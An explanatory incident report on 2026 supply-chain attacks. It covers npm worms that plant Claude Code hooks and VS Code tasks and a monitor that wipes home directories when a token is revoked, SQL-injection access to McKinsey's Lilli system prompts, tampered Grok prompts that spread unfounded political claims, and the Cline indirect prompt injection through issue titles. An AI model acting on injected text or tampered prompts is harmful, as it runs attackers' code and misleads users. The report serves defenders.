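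On 11 May, the attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of open-source tools for building web applications. They did this without stealing a maintainer's password or npm token. According to Snyk, they had proposed a change to TanStack's code from an outside account, and an automatic check had run the proposed code, which put altered files into a cache that the project's build jobs shared. Nearly eight hours later, a routine release job loaded those files, which read a short-lived publishing token from the job's memory. The job's tests failed and it never reached its publishing step, but the malware used the token to publish the packages.

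The cache gave the attackers persistence before they had infected any users. Their proposed change had to run only once, and the files it altered stayed in the cache until a job with more permissions used them.

The malicious versions came from TanStack's real release process, so they carried valid provenance certificates, which record where and how a package was built. Kurmi (2026) points out in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* that a certificate confirms which process produced a package but not whether that process was working as intended. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, discovered the compromise and attributes it to a group called TeamPCP, which has publicly claimed responsibility.

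On 19 May, another wave of attacks hit packages connected with AntV, a set of data visualisation tools, according to VPNCentral's *Over 600 npm package versions hit in Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. Another campaign, Miasma, was active by early June. Corgea (2026) reports that some Miasma packages ran their code through the step in which npm compiles a package's native components. npm starts this step automatically when it finds a particular build file, so a reviewer who checked only for declared install scripts could have missed the code.

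On 4 August, an attacker used the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains keyv and a family of caching packages. Cycode says nobody has confirmed how the attacker got in. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) reconstructs the morning from public records. At 09:04 UTC, automated commits (recorded changes) added start-up entries for Claude Code and VS Code to several branches (parallel versions of the code). Four minutes later, a comment from Wray's account warned that these files were unexpected and that nobody should merge or publish anything before an investigation.

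At 09:12, someone reset the release branch to an earlier state, which removed the start-up entries but not the malicious install script. An automated commit restored the entries about a minute later. The malicious version of keyv reached npm at 09:35. Datadog Security Labs does not identify who wrote the warning or reset the branch. The reset failed much as cleaning SOUL.md did in Zenity's demonstration, because it removed the visible change while something could still restore it.

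### Start-up entries in the agent and the editor

The malware wrote two start-up entries into a project. One was a hook that ran a script whenever a Claude Code session started. The other was a VS Code task that ran a script whenever someone opened the project's folder. Either script could launch the malware again.

As with MemoryTrap, uninstalling the package did not undo these changes, which were in the project's settings folders for Claude Code and VS Code. A developer could therefore remove the malicious package and later run the malware again by asking Claude Code to check for damage.

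Cycode warns that cleaning only one of the two settings folders leaves the other route working. It reports that in the August wave, the Claude Code hook ran a script stored in the VS Code folder, and the VS Code task ran one stored in the Claude Code folder. In that case, the other route still works if a responder deletes only the suspicious entry from one settings file, but it would presumably fail if they delete the whole folder, because that should also remove the script it needs. Elastic Security Labs instead describes each entry as running the script in its own folder, in which case deleting one folder would not disable the other entry. Responders should check both folders whichever description is correct.

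These settings are stored in the project, so they can be copied along with its repository. In August, the worm used stolen GitHub credentials to add both entries to as many as 50 branches of a repository. A developer who downloaded the repository could then run the malware by opening the folder in VS Code or starting Claude Code there, even without installing the malicious package. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), the entry for keyv 6.0.0 in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, also warns that the malware can run when a developer or coding agent opens a copy of the repository.

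This route makes trusting a repository much riskier. In Claude Code, that trust normally covers later changes to the repository, so someone who trusted the keyv repository in July might not have seen a new warning in August. The fixes that stop project settings from running commands before the user accepts the trust dialog would not have helped that person, who had already accepted it.

Cleaning the main branch may not be enough, because the entries return when a developer switches to another affected branch. They also remain in copies that colleagues have already downloaded. A responder has to search every branch and working copy, and then make sure the stolen GitHub credential can't be used to add the entries again.

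The attackers also gave some of their commits the author name "claude". A developer who uses Claude Code could easily mistake such a commit for the agent's own work. Cycode warns that investigators who sort commits by author may examine the agent instead of the compromised human account. Whoever creates a commit can choose its author name, so the name alone is weak evidence of who made it.

The worms also stole data from coding agents. According to Snyk, the May worm read Claude Code's session histories, which can contain code, commands and credentials. The August worm looked for credentials belonging to Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, among others. A list of keys to replace therefore has to include those that appear only in old agent transcripts.

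The start-up entries show that criminals have begun using agent settings for persistence, but not how often the method worked. Neither Cycode nor Elastic Security Labs names anyone infected by opening a repository, or estimates how many infections began that way.

### The token monitor

The TanStack wave also left a program called gh-token-monitor on developers' computers. It ran as a background service under the user's account on Linux and macOS, and restarted after a reboot. Like the start-up entries, it did not need the npm package once installed.

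According to Snyk, the program contacted GitHub every 60 seconds using the token it had stolen. If GitHub's reply showed that the token no longer worked, the program deleted the user's home directory, where people normally keep their documents, projects and settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that the security company Wiz also observed these 60-second checks.

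Kurmi instead describes the monitor as a service that keeps watching for GitHub tokens and sending them to the attackers, and he connects the deletion with an npm token. The malware created a new npm token on the victim's account, with a description threatening that revoking it would wipe the owner's computer. The owner would see this description when reviewing their tokens. Kurmi says revoking the token does trigger a destructive routine. Because the two descriptions of the malware differ on which token triggers the deletion, it is safest to assume that revoking either one could.

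Reports on August disagree in a similar way. Cycode describes the monitor as active, but says that when the stolen token stops working, it now runs whatever instructions the attacker has supplied and then deletes its own records. Datadog Security Labs lists the monitor's files as "dormant" and found no built-in routine for wiping the computer. Both could be partly right, because Datadog also found that the attacker's server could send the worm new code to run. An attacker might have used that channel to install or activate the monitor on selected computers. The lack of a wiping routine in the original file is therefore only weak evidence that the worm couldn't wipe a computer.

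### Whether to revoke first

Revoking a stolen token while the token monitor is still running can cause a developer to lose the contents of their computer. This conflicts with the usual advice, which is to revoke stolen credentials immediately because the attacker can use them until then. The monitor checks every 60 seconds, so a developer who revokes the token first has about 30 seconds on average, and at most about a minute, to find and stop the monitor.

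Most of the detailed guidance recommends disabling the monitor first. Snyk tells users to do this, then remove the start-up entries, then replace credentials. Cycode recommends the same order for the August attack and prefers rebuilding the computer to cleaning it. Kurmi advises isolating the computer and copying its disk for investigators before revoking npm tokens.

Other guidance leaves this step out. According to heise online, Socket told developers in May to replace all secrets immediately. traeai's *Postmortem*, a summary of TanStack's account, also tells users to replace their credentials, but doesn't say what to do about the monitor first. In August, Elastic Security Labs recommended revoking all GitHub tokens on affected machines and did not mention the monitor. It quoted a threat in the worm's commit messages that blocking the stolen token would crash other people's production servers,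 and called this an attempt to intimidate developers. That seems a fair reading of that threat, but a developer who dismissed every such threat as a bluff could have lost their files in May.

Delay is also risky, because an attacker can copy private repositories or publish malicious packages while the responder looks for the monitor. A firm with reliable backups might reasonably prefer losing a few home directories to waiting, since it can restore the directories but can't recall copied source code.

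Disconnecting the computer from the network avoids most of this conflict. Snyk and Cycode say the monitor acts when GitHub replies with an error, and a disconnected computer gets no reply. A responder should therefore be able to disconnect the computer and then revoke the tokens from a clean one. This is an inference from how the monitor works, not a tested procedure. The responder has to remove the monitor or rebuild the computer before reconnecting it, because otherwise the monitor would receive the error and act.

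Build servers need a different order of steps. Many are temporary machines with nothing worth saving in a home directory, but their credentials can publish software to thousands of people. Kurmi therefore advises replacing build-server secrets immediately, while he tells developers to isolate and copy their own machines first. Sources appear to conflict, perhaps partly because some give one order for both kinds of machine.

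### npm turns off install scripts

GitHub, which owns npm, announced in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (9 June 2026) that npm would stop running packages' install scripts unless a project explicitly allowed them. The new version also blocks the automatic compilation step that some Miasma packages had used. By default, it refuses dependencies fetched directly from Git repositories or other web addresses, which would have blocked the dependency that carried the malware in the TanStack wave.

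npm 12 became the standard version in early July, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Developers can still approve individual packages that need install scripts and share the list with their project. GitHub explains that attackers favour install scripts for their speed, because otherwise the malware has to wait until somebody runs the package's code.

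The new default closed one of the worm's main entry routes across the whole ecosystem, but only on computers running npm 12. Four weeks later, the keyv wave still used an install script, and Elastic Security Labs told users to upgrade to npm 12 to block it. Many victims may have been running older versions of npm or may have allowed scripts to run, so the worm's continued spread does not mean the new default failed.

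But the August worm had other routes that did not involve installing anything. The table shows what each remedy covers.

| Route or foothold | What makes it run | Does uninstalling the package remove it? | Does npm 12 block it by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install script | Installing the package | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code hook | Starting a session in the project | No | No |
| VS Code task | Opening the project's folder | No | No |
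| Token monitor | Logging in or restarting the computer | No | No, if it is already there |
| Workflow added to a GitHub repository | New code or a deployment, depending on the version | No | No |
| Stolen credentials | The attacker using them | No | No |

npm 12 can still prevent some of these footholds indirectly. If the install script never runs, it cannot write a hook or install the monitor. It makes no difference to a computer that the worm infected in May, or to a repository that already contains the hook.

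The workflow in the table is an automated job that the worm disguised as a routine security scan. It collected the secrets that a repository's build jobs could access and made them available to the attackers. According to Datadog Security Labs, in August the worm deleted the job's run and branch after collecting the results, though traces could remain in audit logs and run records.

GitHub has also restricted the tokens the worm relied on. Since the end of July, a token that skips two-factor login can no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change who may publish a package, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). Before that, an attacker could use one leaked token to create more and keep access after the owner revoked the first. But in August these tokens could still publish packages directly, which the worm needed to do. GitHub plans to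 end direct publishing with them in January 2027, after which a maintainer will have to approve each release with a second factor.

Other changes address how attackers got into TanStack. In June, GitHub stopped untrusted build jobs from changing the cache used by more privileged jobs, and made its standard tool for fetching code refuse outside proposals in the riskiest situations. GitHub also made Dependabot, its automatic update service, wait three days before proposing a new release, except for security fixes. This delay should help against fast worms. Snyk reports that automated analysis flagged the TanStack packages within six minutes of publication, and Cycode says defenders detected the August wave within hours.

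None of these changes restricts what a repository can put in an agent's settings. Cycode notes that turning off install scripts by hand also blocks only the installation route. Restricting the settings is up to the makers of agents and editors, since npm cannot control what Claude Code or VS Code does when someone opens a folder.

### Package counts and confirmed victims

The published figures for these waves measure different things. For May, *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Silva) counts 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages. The Hacker News (2026) reports more than 170 packages across npm and PyPI, the Python registry, with over 518 million downloads in total. Socket counted 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in the AntV wave.

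Counts for August vary more widely. Elastic Security Labs found more than 400 packages, while the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reports over 1,300 package versions with two billion monthly downloads. Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* found trackers' counts ranging from about 400 to more than 2,200. The counts differ partly because some sources count packages and others count versions or other files.

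Download figures are a poor measure of infections. They mostly reflect a package's normal popularity before the attack, and a single build server can download the same package many times a day. keyv, an extreme case, has roughly 127 million downloads a week, but the malicious release probably reached a tiny fraction of its users because hardly any project would accept version 6.0.0 automatically. Related packages with fewer downloads may well have infected more people.

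The Hacker News also reports at least 400 GitHub repositories holding credentials stolen in the May wave. These are better evidence of harm, because the worm created such repositories only after stealing something. The number of victims may be lower, since one victim's data could fill several repositories, or higher, since the worm had other ways of sending data out.

OpenAI is one confirmed victim. According to Kodem's *TanStack OpenAI Supply Chain Attack*, OpenAI said that the attack affected two employees and that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories those employees could access. OpenAI said the attackers had not compromised user data or production systems. It isolated the affected systems, ended user sessions, and replaced credentials and its software-signing certificates.

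*Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), by the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, gives the fullest account of what can happen after a response that seemed complete. According to the review, the malware ran on the company's build servers on 11 May. The company replaced the credentials it believed the worm had taken, but missed one. On 14 May, an attacker used that credential to change code and began copying all of the company's repositories. Grafana Labs received a ransom demand the next day and refused to pay.

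Grafana Labs learned of the demand on 16 May and confirmed the compromise that evening. It suspended all its GitHub applications within about four hours, and by the end of the next day it had replaced or suspended every credential the attacker might have reached. Mandiant, a security company, investigated and found no evidence of tampering in public repositories or in production code delivered to users. Grafana Labs says its codebase was downloaded but not altered, but Mandiant's narrower finding fits the company's own timeline better, because the timeline records malicious commits that were later removed.

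Grafana Labs traces its loss to a missed credential and does not mention an agent hook. Removing every start-up entry would not have prevented the theft. The company has since introduced a service that issues short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, so a credential that staff overlook should expire before an attacker can do much with it.

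## McKinsey's Lilli and Grok: changing the system prompt in production

The npm worms had to alter agent settings one project at a time. A company that runs one assistant for all its staff usually keeps the system prompt in one place, so an attacker who can edit it can influence everyone who uses the assistant. In March 2026, the security company CodeWall reported that an attacker could have edited the system prompt of Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall does not claim to have done so. In May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and Grok began telling users about an unfounded "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked.

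### Why companies keep prompts in a database

Storing system prompts in a database lets staff correct them in minutes, whereas a prompt written into the program's code can only be changed with a new release. One program can also run many assistants by looking up a different database row for each. When a user sends a message, the program fetches the right row, puts its text before the message and sends both to the model.

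*McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* (D'Angelo, 2026) argues that when the system prompt is stored in a database, anyone who can write to that database can change the assistant's behaviour without releasing new code. Companies often require a second developer's review and tests before releasing code, but an edit to a database row may bypass both. The edit takes effect when the program next reads the row. The same applies to other settings in the database, such as those that determine which documents the assistant searches.

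Changing a prompt this way is a config overwrite. The attacker doesn't need to deceive the model, because the model receives the attacker's text as the operator's own instructions.

### How CodeWall got into Lilli's database

McKinsey launched Lilli, its AI platform, in 2023 for a workforce of more than 43,000. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how CodeWall's own AI agent, which looks for security flaws without human help, attacked Lilli on 28 February 2026. The agent started with only a domain name.

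It found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where Lilli accepted requests from other programs. Twenty-two required no login, and one of those saved users' searches to the database. That endpoint was vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a database to run part of a request as a command.

Lilli's developers had guarded against the usual form of this attack by sending the values in each request separately from the command. But each value came with a field name, and the program copied the names straight into the command. The database's error messages repeated the names, which showed the agent that the names were reaching the database. The agent made fifteen attempts, learning more about the command from each error, until the database returned live data. CodeWall says McKinsey's scanners had found no problems in over two years.

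CodeWall says the agent had read and write access to the entire production database within two hours. CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It also reports finding 95 configurations of system prompts and model settings across 12 model types.

Commentators reported this last figure as 95 writable system prompts, as in Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026). CodeWall may mean that all 95 configurations contained prompts an attacker could rewrite, but its own account doesn't say so. It lists the configurations among things the agent found beyond the database, then says separately that Lilli's prompts were in the database.

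### What CodeWall showed and what it inferred

| Claim | Evidence | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Lilli had a security flaw | CodeWall reported it, and McKinsey confirmed and fixed a vulnerability | Well |
| The agent read live data | CodeWall's account | Plausible, but CodeWall published no queries or screenshots |
| The agent could write to the whole database | CodeWall's account | Plausible, but CodeWall describes no test edit |
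| The agent obtained tens of millions of messages | CodeWall's count of what was accessible | Poorly, because a count doesn't show how many the agent retrieved |
| An attacker could have rewritten the prompts without anyone noticing | CodeWall's inference from write access and the location of the prompts | Rewriting follows if both are as described, but nobody tested whether McKinsey would notice |

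The most detailed criticism is Edward Kiledjian's *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (2026). Kiledjian, a security analyst, finds the flaw credible but objects that CodeWall blurs the difference between data its agent could reach, data it read and data it copied. He also doubts that CodeWall has given enough detail to support its claim of full access within two hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* (2026) is similarly cautious, describing the access as reported and the exposure of data as alleged.

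CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the result sound dramatic, since it sells automated security testing and used the post to look for customers. But its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey had proofread and amended the post before the two agreed on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, which makes it less likely that CodeWall invented them outright but doesn't mean McKinsey endorsed them.

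CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because the trail depends on whether the company records database changes and keeps earlier versions of its prompts. He is right that CodeWall can't establish the claim in general, and it offers no evidence about what McKinsey recorded. However, an attacker's edit could look like any other write by the application.

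McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (11 March 2026) says the firm fixed the issue within hours of confirming it. According to McKinsey, an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised third party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

McKinsey's finding could be true even if CodeWall's account is accurate. Employee identifiers and system prompts are not necessarily client data, and the agent may never have opened most of what it could reach. But the finding does not rule out changes to the prompts, which matter more for persistence. An attacker could rewrite a prompt without reading any client data, and McKinsey did not say whether its investigators had checked for such changes.

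It is also unclear how far back they looked. CodeWall published nine days after its agent found the flaw, and Kiledjian considers that a short time to establish that nobody else had used it. There is no public evidence that anyone else used the flaw or that anyone altered a prompt.

### Why fixing the flaw would not restore a prompt

Suppose an attacker had used the flaw in January to add a sentence to Lilli's prompt, telling it to play down a certain kind of risk when assessing a deal. According to CodeWall's timeline, McKinsey closed all the unauthenticated endpoints on 2 March. That would have stopped further edits through them, but Lilli would have kept loading the sentence in every conversation that used that prompt.

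To find the sentence, a responder would have to compare the current prompt, word for word, with a known-good copy. The best copy is the text that staff approved, if they stored it where an attacker with database access couldn't change it. A database backup is riskier because McKinsey hasn't said when the flaw appeared, so even a fairly old backup might contain the edit.

The responder should check the full prompt that the model receives as well as the row in the database, because the program may combine several rows or use a cached copy. They should also compare older backups with the versions approved at the time. An attacker could have changed the prompt for a month and then restored the original, so today's text would match the approved version even though a month of advice was unreliable. Wharton recommends asking after such an incident whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and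 whether staff need to recheck its output.

Some prompts may have no approved version. CodeWall counted 384,000 AI assistants on the platform, and employees presumably set up many of them for themselves. If each assistant has its own instructions, only the person who wrote them may be able to recognise a sentence that an attacker added.

Asking the assistant test questions is a poor substitute for comparing the text of its system prompt with a trusted copy. Almost any set of tests would miss an instruction that applies only to questions about one company. Leong's agents likewise looked safe until the task changed.

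### The unauthorised change to Grok

xAI's statement of 15 May 2025 appears in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. According to xAI, someone modified the prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on X, the social network, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy. xAI said that whoever made it had circumvented the existing code review process for prompts.

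The change came from inside the company, not from an outside intruder. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributes it to an xAI employee, whom the company did not name. VentureBeat notes that xAI also didn't explain exactly what had changed or how the change got past review. Grok generated replies to users that blamed a rogue employee, but these add no evidence, because a model has no independent information about who edited its prompt.

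The public noticed the change first, when Grok answered questions about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's statistics with replies about South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern, on 14 May. xAI then restored the previous version of the prompt. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that the behaviour lasted a few hours.

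The Grok incident confirms CodeWall's inference that a single edit can change an assistant's behaviour for many users at once, but not that the change would go unnoticed. Grok posts its replies in public, and this instruction affected conversations where it was obviously out of place. Lilli's replies go to one consultant at a time, and a careful attacker would choose an instruction that produced plausible answers. Any subtle edits that went unnoticed elsewhere would be missing from the public record.

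An earlier change to Grok was closer to that kind. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had worked at OpenAI and said the company reverted the change once people pointed it out, according to Fortune (2025). Few people would have noticed from Grok's answers alone that it was leaving sources out. The users found the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt.

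The May change may also have affected Grok's answers on other subjects. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations*. The Decoder suggests that a general instruction to distrust mainstream accounts could explain both this answer and the remarks about South Africa. If so, someone who checked only whether Grok had stopped mentioning South Africa would have missed the effects on other subjects.

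xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, so moving Lilli's prompts out of the database and into reviewed code would not by itself be enough. The company also has to make sure that nobody can change the live prompt by another route.

### The controls xAI announced

xAI announced three measures after the May incident. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and invite comments on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems had missed.

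The second measure addresses the cause most directly, but xAI gave too little detail for outsiders to judge it. The first is easier to check, because xAI has a public GitHub repository of prompts for its chat assistant and the bot on X. The repository could help outsiders catch a change like the one in February, but only if the published text matches what Grok is using.

In July 2025, the prompts xAI had published for Grok did not match the one in use. Grok had posted antisemitic messages, which xAI blamed on an update to code that fed into the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI identified several lines of the prompt as the cause. Willison pointed out that one of them, an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was updating the public repository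 by hand, and he urged it to publish each new prompt automatically.

The problem seems to have recurred the following month. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to the prompt in late August and published them only later. Those instructions were meant to make Grok safer, but a harmful instruction could be missing from the public copy in the same way. A responder who compared that copy with the approved version would find no difference, because the harmful instruction would appear only in the prompt in use.

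xAI (2026) has since named insiders among the threats its security must address, in the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* that took effect on 30 June. The framework also lists comments on X as one way of detecting incidents, which is how the May change came to light. It describes system prompts as one of the safeguards that make Grok refuse harmful requests. An unauthorised edit could therefore remove a protection as easily as the May edit added a political message, and users who never made a harmful request would see nothing unusual.

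## Cline: the workflow was removed but an exposed token still worked

A stolen credential is harder for responders to find than a rewritten system prompt, because the attacker's copy is on the attacker's computer and not in the company's database. In February 2026, someone used an exposed npm token to publish an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. Cline's developers had closed the way in eight days earlier and had since assured the researcher who reported it that none of the old tokens worked.

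### An agent that sorted bug reports

People report bugs in Cline by opening an issue on its GitHub page. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers added a workflow (an automated GitHub job) that passed each new issue to another AI agent, Claude Code, to analyse and answer. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, which put the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands.

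In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed that this left the job open to indirect prompt injection. An issue title that called an extra installation step necessary could get Claude to run an attacker's code. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, and Claude complied every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, compares the arrangement to letting every GitHub user run commands on the build machine.

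The job had little worth stealing apart from an Anthropic API key. It could read the code and write to issues but not change the code, and only other jobs had the publishing credentials. Someone who reviewed only this job's permissions might have thought it fairly safe.

However, the bug-sorting job shared a cache with the release process. GitHub stores files between build jobs to save time, and every job on a repository's main branch can use the same cache by default. A job with limited permissions can't overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub discards the least recently used entries once the cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker who controlled the bug-sorting job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the genuine entries, then replace them with altered files. Cline's nightly job, which published test versions, would load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the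 publishing credentials. The attackers who compromised TanStack three months later also used a shared cache.

The nightly job had tokens for npm and two editor extension stores, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. These tokens could publish full releases as well as test versions, because the stores tie a token to a publisher, npm ties it to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and npm package for both.

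### Eight days with the wrong token deleted

The dates below come from Rizwan and Khan. The times are Pacific and come from GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official security advisory.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Within 30 minutes, Cline removes the vulnerable jobs and begins replacing credentials, but it deletes the wrong npm token |
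| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan they have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all earlier tokens |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. | Someone uses the exposed npm token to publish Cline 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 11:30 a.m. | Cline marks version 2.3.0 as deprecated, and revokes the correct token the same day |

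Khan had also emailed Cline on the day of his report, followed up a week later, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and written again on 7 February. Cline fixed the flaw only after he made it public.

Cline had removed the vulnerable jobs before the release of 17 February, so the release can't literally have exploited the same flaw, although Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes it that way. Whoever published the release had a token that someone had presumably copied earlier, and the token still worked after the jobs were removed.

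Khan forwarded the anonymous emailer's claim that somebody could still publish with a stolen token, which gave Cline a chance to find its mistake. Cline replied that it had checked every release since 21 December and found none that it hadn't authorised. This was correct, but it showed only that nobody had used a stolen token to publish yet. Snyk's timeline records a second round of credential replacement on 11 February, which, if it happened, missed the same token.

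Cline had also told Khan that production releases required a maintainer's approval, which helped reduce exposure. But the approval applied only to releases that went through Cline's own process, and someone with the npm token could publish directly to npm without it.

### Why the management page showed no tokens

After deleting the token, Cline's team checked npm's token management page for the organisation. According to Rizwan, the page showed zero active tokens because it did not list the exposed one, but he doesn't explain why it was missing. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that version 2.3.0 came from the npm user account clinebotorg. The exposed token may have belonged to that account, which would explain why the organisation's page didn't list it, but this is a guess.

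A token's absence from a list is evidence that it was deleted only if the list included it beforehand. If the team had looked for the exposed token on that page before deleting anything, they would have learned that they were looking in the wrong place. They understandably accepted the result, since zero active tokens is what people hope to see after a clean-up.

A better check is to try the token before and after revoking it, using a harmless request that requires a login, such as looking up which account the token belongs to. The request should succeed the first time and fail the second. Without the first attempt, a failure might only mean that the responder had copied the token incorrectly or that the service was down.

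This test requires the old token, so the team should keep its stored copy until it has run the test. Many build systems won't display a stored secret, so the test may have to run as a build job before anyone overwrites the value. If the token is already gone, the team can compare its fingerprint, a short identifying value, with that of the token it revoked. Cline now requires both kinds of check. The team should run the test on a clean machine, and should first isolate any computer that may contain malware that reacts to revocation.

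Lists still help responders find forgotten credentials, because a test covers only the tokens they already know about. Any tokens that an attacker created with a stolen one need their own tests.

### What version 2.3.0 left on users' machines

Rizwan reports that Cline compared version 2.3.0 with the previous release, file by file. The main program was identical. The only changes were a new version number and an install script that installed OpenClaw system-wide. Cline found no unauthorised releases of its VS Code extension or JetBrains plugin.

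Updating to version 2.4.0 replaced Cline but left OpenClaw in place, because npm treats OpenClaw as a separate program, so users had to uninstall it themselves. Rizwan's instructions include this step, but GitLab's listed solution is only to upgrade Cline. Someone who relied on GitLab's solution, or on a scanner that checked only Cline's version number, could have thought the machine was clean while OpenClaw was still installed.

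Security companies disagree about how serious this was. In *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, StepSecurity's Likhith (2026) calls OpenClaw a persistent foothold because it runs as a background service that survives reboots and can execute commands. Plate says this release neither installed nor started that service. Plate's account is more convincing because it concerns this release, while Likhith seems to describe OpenClaw in normal use. Likhith also warns of a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the script requested the latest version, which should have included the fix.

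OpenClaw does nothing unless someone starts it. Version 2.3.0 also contained no channel for sending it commands, such as the Telegram bot used in Zenity Labs' demonstration. Leaving OpenClaw installed would still be unwise, because a later intruder could use it, and Snyk says security tools may classify it as ordinary developer software.

The advice on passwords and keys differs for the same reason. Plate says users did not need to replace any, while Snyk recommends replacing every credential accessible on the machine. Plate's advice fits what the release contained, but anyone who found OpenClaw running without having started it would be right to follow Snyk's.

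StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads of the release. This is plausible because Plate's figure of 418,545 downloads over 30 days averages roughly 4,650 every eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. These figures don't measure how many people were affected.

The impact was low because the publisher chose not to do more damage, not because of Cline's defences. The publisher could have used the same token to release a version of Cline that stole its users' keys.

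### The controls Cline adopted

StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. According to Likhith, Cline's earlier releases had come from its automated build process with a provenance certificate, whereas this one came from a user account and had none. A missing certificate is a useful warning when a package normally has one, but malicious packages can also have valid certificates, as the TanStack ones did. npm still let people install version 2.3.0, which remained available for about eight hours before Cline deprecated it. Plate found that people could still download the package file after that.

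Cline's releases had the certificate because Cline used trusted publishing, in which the build service proves its identity to npm and receives a short-lived credential for each release. But Plate concludes from the package records that Cline still allowed publishing with ordinary tokens. If so, Cline could probably have revoked the exposed token without disrupting its releases.

Rizwan says npm publishing now uses only the short-lived credentials. Cline has also removed the AI bug-sorting jobs and stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. Any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. When Rizwan wrote, Cline was still setting up a process for handling vulnerability reports, with response deadlines and a monitored mailbox.

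Ending the use of long-lived tokens seems the most valuable change, because it leaves no npm token for someone to overlook. It doesn't help if an attacker can run code inside the release job, as in the TanStack attack, so Cline's decision to stop using caches in such jobs also matters. Khan had recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate name with their own credentials, so that credentials stolen from the nightly job could not affect full releases. Rizwan's list of changes does not include this.

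### Who took the token, and when

Rizwan attributes the release to "a third party" and gives no date for the theft. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* likewise lists an unknown actor.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, by the security researcher Michael Bargury (2026), is the most detailed investigation. Bargury used an AI tool to help search public archives of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January (UTC). The issue's title contained an injection much like Khan's, although Khan did not publish his findings until 9 February. Khan confirmed to Bargury that his test copy of the repository had been public, so anyone could have seen the method there from 2 January.

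Khan had separately noticed failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that suggested someone had tampered with the cache. Together, these findings suggest that someone took the token in late January or early February. If so, Cline could probably have prevented the theft by acting on Khan's report within three weeks. But the failures don't show that any job sent a token to an attacker, and Bargury could not recover the scripts that the injection was meant to run.

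Bargury attributes both the theft and the release, with high confidence, to the account that opened the issue. He thinks its owner was a bug hunter, partly because the release did no damage and the same account had tested a similar weakness in a repository belonging to the software company New Relic. He makes a good case that this account attacked Cline's bug-sorting job. His case that it was also behind the npm release 20 days later is weaker, because he presents no direct evidence of that. The account's owner could have passed the token to someone else, or another person could have taken it independently.

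Khan denies owning the account and says he tested only on his copy. In *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a published log of Bargury's investigation, the AI tool distinguishes Khan from the account's owner because their test code reported back to different web addresses. This is weak evidence, since one person can use several.

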